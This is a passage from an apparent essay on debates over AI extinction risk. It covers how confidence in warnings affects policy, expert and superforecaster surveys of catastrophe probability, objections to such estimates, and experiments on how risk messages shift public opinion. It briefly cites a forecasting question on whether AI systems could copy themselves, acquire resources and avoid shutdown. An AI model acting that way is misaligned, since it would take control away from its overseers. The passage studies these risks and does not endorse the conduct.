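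Shlegeris agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but he warned against treating a belief as obvious when listeners do not find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may feel unable to ask for reasons. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend. His concern was that people get lost in disputes over whether the chance of extinction is about 25% or above 90%, so a politician who asks one of them how bad things look gets a muddle of percentages. People at both ends of that range mostly agree that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, that this is reckless, and that the world would be better off if they stopped. Soares thinks they should say this first.

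Shlegeris doubted that disputes about percentages were the main cause of such hesitation, and could think of nobody who spoke to officials this way for that reason. Another critic, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the estimate of more than 98%, and worries that MIRI's overconfidence has already damaged the issue's credibility. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Semafor's Reed Albergotti, in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), that some people may be turned off, but argued that somebody has to say what is happening and "see how the world responds".

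### When the probability changes the policy

Another commenter rejected Soares's advice because he did not agree that the companies should simply stop. At 25%, he said, a movement to stop AI would make many possible futures much worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime was intolerable and had to end. They were right in a sense, but the possible replacements varied so much in how bad they might be that the leftists should not have made the demand so confidently.

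Whether 25% and 90% lead to different policies depends on how much a measure reduces the risk and how much it costs. Let everything that people would lose in a catastrophe count as 100%. If $p$ is the probability of catastrophe and $r$ is the share of that risk that a measure removes, the measure is worth taking when its cost $c$, on the same scale, is below

$$c < r \times p$$

A worldwide halt that halved the risk of catastrophe would be worth up to 5% of everything at stake to someone who puts that risk at 10%, and up to 47.5% to someone who puts it at 95%.

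| Measure | Share of risk removed | Cost | Worth at 10% | Worth at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | one tenth | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Worldwide halt | one half | 20% | 5% | 47.5% |

Both people should support the tests and reports, but only the one at 95% should support the halt. If the halt causes a loss of 20%, it becomes worthwhile when the probability reaches 40%. The people in Soares's example, at 25% and 90%, would accept losses of up to 12.5% and 45% respectively, so they disagree about the halt only if the loss lies between those figures.

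The downsides of a ban are disputed, and Soares thinks they would be small. He argues that governments would monitor the specialised chips and huge data centres that train advanced models, while existing chatbots could keep running, so most consumers would hardly notice. But he also says that if diplomacy failed, governments would have to stop a country that defied the ban, by sabotage if necessary, and he cites the 2025 American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as a precedent. The downsides therefore include the risk of war.

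On the earlier assumption that superhuman AI could prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year halt would lose 300 million lives, about 3.75% of the people now alive. A halt that halved a 10% risk would remove 5 percentage points, so on this narrow count even someone who puts the risk that low should accept it. This helps explain how Hinton could sign a call for a ban on superintelligence while giving a figure of 10 to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Are you just pessimistic?* that a fifty-fifty chance would be "way more than sufficient" for an aggressive international response. They insist on the higher number partly because they think governments will respond badly if they do not understand why the danger exists.

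The formula counts the cost in full whatever happens, but people can only miss lost benefits if they would have survived to enjoy them. If the risk is 95%, going ahead leaves a 5% chance of survival, and a halt that halves the risk leaves 52.5%. The halt would then be worth it even if it destroyed 90% of the value of the future. If the risk is 10%, the halt is worth it only if it destroys no more than a little over 5% of that value, so correcting for survival widens the gap between the two camps.

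People at different probabilities may also disagree about $r$. Somebody at 10% may think that five more years of safety research would halve the risk. Soares says that a halt cannot last forever and doubts that present methods will produce a solution, so he would most like to use the time to make humans more intelligent, in the hope that they could find one. If a five-year halt only reduced the risk from 95% to 90%, it would be worth 5% of the stakes to him, as much as it is worth to somebody who thinks it would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. A high probability is therefore a much stronger argument for a long halt than for a short pause.

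The Iranian comparison points to a difference between people with moderate and high estimates of the risk, which remains even if a halt gives up nothing of value. Suppose a halt has a two in three chance of halving the risk and a one in three chance of going wrong, perhaps by driving the work into secret military programmes. For somebody who puts the risk at 25%, a failed halt might raise it by 30 percentage points. The expected gain is two thirds of 12.5 points, or about 8, and the expected loss is a third of 30, or 10, so the halt does more harm than good. For somebody who puts the risk at 90%, it can rise by at most 10 points, so the expected gain is 30 points and the expected loss about 3. The person at 25% therefore has good reason to ask who would run the halt, and how, before joining a call for one.

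## Surveys of experts and the spread of their estimates

Whether a worldwide halt seems wise depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters to estimate that likelihood. The typical estimate is above zero but far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty. Individual estimates range from 0 to 100%, and both sides of the debate cite that spread as evidence.

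### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has put nearly identical questions to AI researchers in four surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which produced the 5% figure that Bengio uses to reject the comparison with Pascal's wager. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". To test how much the wording mattered, they gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

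| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. The median in the middle row was twice that in the top row, which is inconsistent. A disaster caused by loss of control is one of the disasters that AI could cause, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. Specifying how the disaster would happen probably makes it easier to imagine.

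Few respondents were sure what the outcome would be. About 68% thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would probably turn out well for humanity. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

AI Impacts' fourth survey, published in September 2026 using answers collected in December 2024, supersedes these results. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

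The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to be 5% or 10% and to jump from one to the other once half of them answer 10% or more. That share was already close to half in 2023. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

If Bengio had followed his own advice to average expert opinion, he would have quoted about 16% from the 2023 survey, more than three times the median he gave. He was one of the respondents who agreed to be named, though one answer among thousands makes no difference to a median.

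The researchers' worries did not lead them to agree on a policy. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress and 29% said the current pace. Safety research had much more support, with 72% wanting society to prioritise it more. The scenarios that worried them most were the spread of false information and the manipulation of public opinion. Fewer than half thought that powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern.

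Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name a different main concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* criticises what appears to be the same study, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), for a response rate of only 4%.

The technology site Cybernews ran the most recent poll, questioning 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 16% wanted to suspend it temporarily. The apparent move towards caution since 2024 is uncertain, because Cybernews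 asked a different question of a much smaller group. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* explains that the poll accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even one that had not been peer-reviewed.

### What forecasters answer

AI researchers know about AI but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore compared experts with *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier prediction contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe its 2022 tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made predictions, then argued about them in teams over several months.

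The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would kill everyone. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. The debates hardly narrowed the gap, although the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments.

FRI then looked for the cause of the gap in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, and asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire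 resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when a disaster might happen. This helps Bengio, whose argument depends on nobody being able to rule out an early disaster, but the sceptics can still say that there is plenty of time.

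Both studies describe opinion before the events of 2026. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public, and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. In *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, Insider.gr calls these polls the best attempt it knows of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg's own answer was that nobody knows, but "probably not", though the odds remain worryingly high. On nearer-term questions, Portfolio reports, the panel's median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories did.

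Open forecasting sites give lower estimates than the AI Impacts surveys. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Metaculus, a prediction site whose users, as of March 2026, put the chance of human extinction or near extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points. Some of the difference must come from the questions, since AI Impacts also counted futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

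### Two ways to read the disagreement

The commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. This spread supports a hedged warning. Well-informed people who have looked at much the same facts have not agreed that the danger is negligible, so a government cannot honestly plan as if it were. They have not agreed that disaster is nearly certain either, which counts against MIRI's confidence. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude from their 2023 survey answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible.

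Hanania reads the same figures as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. Outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but here there isn't one. If three thermometers in one room showed 1, 10 and 25 degrees, most people would stop trusting them. Hanania's post carried advertising from Mechanize, whose founders attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments as unfalsifiable, but that doesn't affect whether his point is right.

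One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% justify nearly the same policy, because in both cases people should try to make extinction many times less likely. That is true of measures with small downsides. But the exact number matters for a halt with large downsides, as the comparison between people at 10% and at 95% showed, so the spread of estimates is a serious problem in that case.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

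Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that these estimates carry too little information to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the political principle that a democratic state must justify any restriction on people's freedom in terms that reasonable people can accept. If the state restricts who may build or publish AI because of a 5% chance of extinction, it must be able to explain where the 5% comes from.

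Narayanan and Kapoor consider how someone could justify a probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer estimates the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but there is no such record for extinction from AI, and no class of past events is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion, but no comparable theory connects the design of an AI system to the fate of humanity. That leaves personal judgement, and they think that expressing a judgement as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

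People trust the judgement of weather forecasters and superforecasters because they have a record of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on ordinary questions says little about skill with very rare events, because small probabilities are so hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, when the true chance is 0.1%. Probably none of them will happen. But even if her figures were right, there would be about a 5% chance that none happened, so it takes about 300 settled questions to be fairly sure that her estimates were too high, even when they are ten times too high. Nobody could collect such a record for human extinction.

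They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI might destroy the world are more likely to study the subject and so to be counted as experts on it. Multiplying such estimates by an enormous loss also raises the problem of Pascal's wager again.

Wording can change such guesses greatly. Grace and colleagues cite a test from FRI's tournament report in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X", gave answers nearly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts points out that this is a single surprising result, and that people whose real guess is tiny would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. Its own respondents who had thought most about the subject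 gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which would be unexpected if reflection made the risk look a million times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not show that the risk is small, because it applies to Huang's zero and the superforecasters' 0.4% as much as to an estimate of 5%. They conclude that governments should not base costly restrictions on any of these numbers. They therefore disagree with Bengio about the burden of proof, which he puts on people who see no danger and they put on people who want to restrict others.

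*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes an alternative to precaution. It predicts that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control, and it acknowledges that others see the future quite differently. Because nobody can assign reliable odds to these views, it recommends policies that would help whichever view is right. Its general strategy is *resilience*, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, including unforeseen harm. This covers stronger cyber defences, better evidence about how AI fails in use, and healthy democratic institutions. The paper opposes keeping powerful AI in very few hands because, if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, doing so would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a handful of systems that could all fail in the same way.

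Resilience works if people can still recover. Bengio fears a harm that nobody could undo, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the critical attempt comes only once, so to them a plan for repairing the damage misses the main case. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this assumes the scenario in dispute. Still, someone who believes only in resilience has good reason to want a record of every containment failure, which Bengio and Hinton called for in the October 2026 letter they signed.

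### Bengio's reply

Bengio answered this kind of objection in a 2024 essay published the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's. He concedes that pooled judgements cannot determine policy on their own, but argues that they are still "an important signal", because experts' intuition draws on an understanding of their field that they cannot fully put into words.

People develop good intuition where they can quickly see whether a guess was right. AI researchers get this feedback constantly on whether a method will work, but get none on whether a superhuman system would seize power. Their intuition therefore deserves more trust on the speed of progress than on the chance of extinction, though even on speed their record is poor.

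Bengio relies more on arguments that are "not fully quantitative". One can ask what would happen if people built a superintelligence with dangerous goals, and then whether each step is plausible. He concludes that the lack of good numbers is a reason to invest in understanding, measuring and reducing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay for better evidence. But they would not accept a chain of plausible steps as grounds for restrictions, whereas Bengio would, at least for superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe.

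AI Impacts claims less for its surveys than either side's argument needs. It calls the answers rough estimates and recommends urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action based on the exact figures. It thinks the surveys are mainly useful for disproving the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. They do that well, because even a very unreliable estimate is good evidence that the person who gave it is worried.

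### Who answers, and what they have in mind

Nine in ten researchers did not reply to the December 2024 invitation, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% who gave such answers would represent about 34% of everyone invited. The median would be lower, but about a third of the researchers invited would still see a substantial danger.

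AI Impacts doubts that the response bias is that strong. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered participants $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when extinction came up. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia responded less often than others, and their median estimates were higher, which suggests that their underrepresentation made the overall result too low.

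Its strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so campaigners cannot have produced it. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as the whole group, much of the group's answer may be a first impression. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs.

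Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, on which Soares's argument depends. The least worried experts knew the fewest such concepts. The experts also fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Knowledge and worry may be linked because the arguments convince people who learn them, or equally because worried people seek out the arguments, as Sempere suspects.

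The survey also probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who are closest to the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that these companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. Some of these people have given estimates in interviews. In a video series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews are not a fair sample either, since Palisade admits that it went through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

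Even a perfect sample would not show how much of each estimate refers to extinction, because AI Impacts deliberately combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their estimate on extinction itself, but the public has mostly heard about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI in November 2026 still describing the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". People in both camps repeat the version that mentions only extinction, which overstates what researchers said.

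The question also doesn't specify what governments will do in the meantime. As one of Hanania's readers pointed out, a researcher who answers 2% may think AI is fairly safe, or may think it dangerous but expect strict laws in time. Two people who give the same number could therefore disagree about every bill. Hinton's 10 to 20% has the same defect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a lecture audience the AI Impacts question but told them to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. They also warn that a career in AI may attract people who expect its problems to be solvable, which would make researchers' estimates too low.

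### Have the forecasters been right so far?

Nobody can check the estimates of catastrophe, but predictions of AI progress can be checked, and so far both groups have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date had hardly moved by 2022, but it came forward to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the next. If forecasters had been using all the available evidence, surprises in either direction should have been about equally common. The repeated moves to earlier dates suggest that they kept underestimating the trend.

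Mathematics is a sharper test of the forecasts. In FRI's tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in 2025, more than a decade earlier than the Metaculus forecasts that Kestin and Soares cite. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals. If Christiano was even roughly right that AI achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, their estimate was much too long.

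Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, the estimate was 17 years away. When they named years and asked for the probability, the estimate was 34 years away. Respondents put the date almost 70 years later when asked about every occupation instead of every task. Someone could therefore use the same survey to argue that researchers expect such AI soon or that they don't expect it for a century.

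The superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of catastrophe and made the larger mistake about the Olympiad, so a government should be cautious about treating their 0.4% as the more professional number. The higher estimates could still be wrong, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be correct that people will keep it under control. Researchers seem to treat speed and control as nearly separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, which leaves much less time to make it safe. Yet their mean estimate of extinction or disempowerment moved by about one point or less on each of the two questions asked in both years.

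## Experiments on how risk messages change opinions

Experiments can show which warnings about AI change people's minds, while surveys only record what people believe. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read different messages, so any later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the messages. The seven experiments below varied the tone, topic or argument of a message about AI. None varied only how confident the warning was, so none directly compares Hinton's way of speaking with that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

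### Small shifts in belief

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared three tones in a survey of 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how fast AI is advancing and how future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors use them or because people lose control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the three.

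Everyone then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the fear group, 9% chose the top score, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest score was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect.

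All three articles made the same hedged claim that AI could lead to a catastrophe, so we can learn about the effects of emotion from these results, but little about the effects of certainty. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so, as a commenter pointed out, some other feature of the articles might explain the differences. She also urges caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

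Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, guarded against that problem. They preregistered their three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between groups.

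The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the headlines raised the rating by 0.31 points, but that result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

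They mainly wanted to test a complaint that critics also make to Bengio, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after the correction. In the third, which was larger, the rating rose by 0.11, which was not significant. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open whether existential warnings distract ministries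 and research funders, which have fixed budgets and staff.

Ratings on a short scale are hard to compare with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. In four small polls, about 570 Americans in total instead estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, both before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, both higher than the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

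In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer before and after reading, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling argument. It did poorly at raising estimates, so the answers contain some information, but people may call a message compelling without being convinced by it.

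The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. One reader of the results suggested that this was because the text put experts' estimates at around 5%, while most respondents had started higher. If people move towards the number they hear, 5% will reassure anyone who started above it. This is a problem for Bengio, who uses the 5% figure to show that the danger is too large to ignore. On the same assumption, Hinton's 10 to 20% would raise the estimates of roughly half of these respondents and lower those of anyone who started above 20%.

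Noah Wilson got much stronger results from a pilot study of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts: a summary of experts' views, an explanation of why AI might pursue goals that people never gave it, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% were more in favour of federal regulation.

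However, Wilson had no control group, and he asked people how the reading had changed them instead of measuring their opinions before and after. Respondents can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and relatives may want to give it. The four polls asked people for a number twice, and only one in five raised it. In Wilson's study, the loss-of-control story scored highest and the explanation of AI goals lowest, but the differences among the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

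For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field ran a similar experiment on AI experts, randomly giving each of them one of four texts. These were a summary of the risks by Stuart Russell, a leading researcher; Bill Joy's influential older warning about technology in general; a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, set in the near future; and, as a control, an ordinary *WIRED* news story that did not mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

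Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most plausible. Field reports that texts with expert backing generally did a little better than alarmist ones. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization", and another of naive extrapolation from a graph. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, the study would more likely than not have missed a half-point difference on the five-point scale. Russell's and Aschenbrenner's texts also differ in author, argument and style, so even a clear preference for one would be hard to explain.

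### Support for regulation

People can become more worried about AI without wanting the government to act. An experiment with 3,165 Americans in May 2024 measured worry and support for government action separately. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another read an article of similar length on the harm it might do in the same areas. A control group read only the definition.

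| Answer, on a seven-point scale | Change after the article on harms | Change after the article on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on daily life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | no significant change |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | +0.31 | no significant change |

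The article on harms changed beliefs about AI nearly four times as much as it changed support for regulation. This may be partly because many people already favoured regulation, which left less room for an increase. The article also raised agreement with the statement in the last row, a rough everyday version of the precautionary principle. It weakened people's belief that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points. Bengio and Hinton speak as scientists, so a warning that reduces trust in science could also reduce their own influence.

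The article dealt with surveillance, lost jobs and medical errors and did not mention extinction. An earlier American experiment used a single sentence saying that AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read the sentence, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read it. The two experiments' results probably differed more because of the messages' length and detail than because of their subject.

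Johanna asked her participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, which is close to what Hinton now proposes. All three of her articles raised support. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hope article were more likely to think regulation would work and to find the article credible. But whichever article people read, the more fear they felt while reading, the more they supported regulation.

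The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article raised support for a pause the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense, because people who think ordinary safety measures will succeed have less reason to stop the work. Hinton's assurance that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing may therefore suit his demand for a regulator, and the alarm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may suit its demand for a halt. That is only a hint, since a six-month pause is a much smaller step than a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The links with emotion are also weaker evidence than the comparison of articles, because Johanna assigned the articles at random but could not assign feelings. People who already distrusted AI may have felt more fear and wanted more regulation for that reason.

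Negative messages also raised support for regulation in an experiment on AI's environmental effects. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist hardly mattered. Bengio and Hinton's supporters often cite their prizes as a reason to listen, but the experiment is a poor test of a Nobel laureate's influence because its scientist was unnamed.

### Willingness to act

Campaigners need people to write to their representatives, which is harder to achieve than agreement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four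 messages at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

Messages on jobs did best, followed by those on children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth out of six. Wording generally mattered less than theme, but one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. The other two mental health messages were picked as best about as often as worst.

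Because respondents had to choose between messages, the method measures only relative appeal. One of the six themes had to finish last even if all of them would have moved people to act. The researchers had no control group and did not count actual petitions or letters. They also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public over AI, though their result goes against the message that many of their allies prefer.

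Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. The researchers think people will notice a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it. They acknowledge nobody has directly tested these explanations on warnings about AI. If the explanations are right, they also apply to Bengio and Hinton's hedged warning, which concerns death, growth and an event nobody has experienced.

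They suggest that campaigners start with jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to win general measures that would also help against catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. But they warn that such a campaign may get no further than parental controls on chatbots. The former PauseAI campaigner who commented on Soares's essay would also doubt the first step, and the message test cannot prove him wrong, because it measured only what people say would move them.

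Johanna asked participants how likely they were to look for more information about AI risk, or start a conversation about it, within six months. Both the fear article and the hope article increased these intentions a little, and any strong emotion seemed to increase them. Hoes and Gilardi also invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article reports only the results on beliefs.

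Intentions and opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. They measured changes in opinion and real actions, such as signing petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots were good at changing both, but the researchers found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. Eight strategies designed to get people to act all did so better than the best strategy for changing opinions, and they differed little from one another. If the same is true of essays and interviews about AI, the message that causes the most worry may not prompt the most letters to Congress. A clear request that is easy to carry out may matter more than how frightening the odds sound.

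### Which experiments vary confidence

The seven experiments are easiest to compare by what differed between the messages.

| Experiment | What differed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna | tone | people who read no article |
| Hoes and Gilardi | topic | people who saw no headlines |
| Polls on eleven arguments | argument | people who read the decoy |
| Mock news articles on AI | benefits or harms | people who read only a definition |
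| Wilson | argument | none |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | author, argument and tone | people who read an ordinary news story |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | topic and wording | none; messages compete with one another |

The articles may well have differed unintentionally in how confident they sounded, since frightening articles often sound more certain than hopeful ones. A reader's reaction to a frightening article may come from the fear, the content or the certainty, and these designs cannot separate the three.

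The closest thing to a test of hedging happened by chance in the polls on eleven arguments. In the first poll, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and of the 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. A speaker who hedges by fairly describing the other side may therefore lower the estimates of listeners who had not yet heard it. But the polls were small, and the pollsters ran them one after another instead of randomly assigning people to a version. Listing objections is also different from admitting that one does not know the odds.

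The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. Its *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes the evidence, which includes interviews, group discussions and experimental surveys of 8,255 American adults. The institute was looking for ways to promote AI that reduces bias and serves marginalised communities, so its advice may not count against the high-confidence framing. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is also conditional, so "inevitable" does not quite describe it.

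### Admitting uncertainty in other fields

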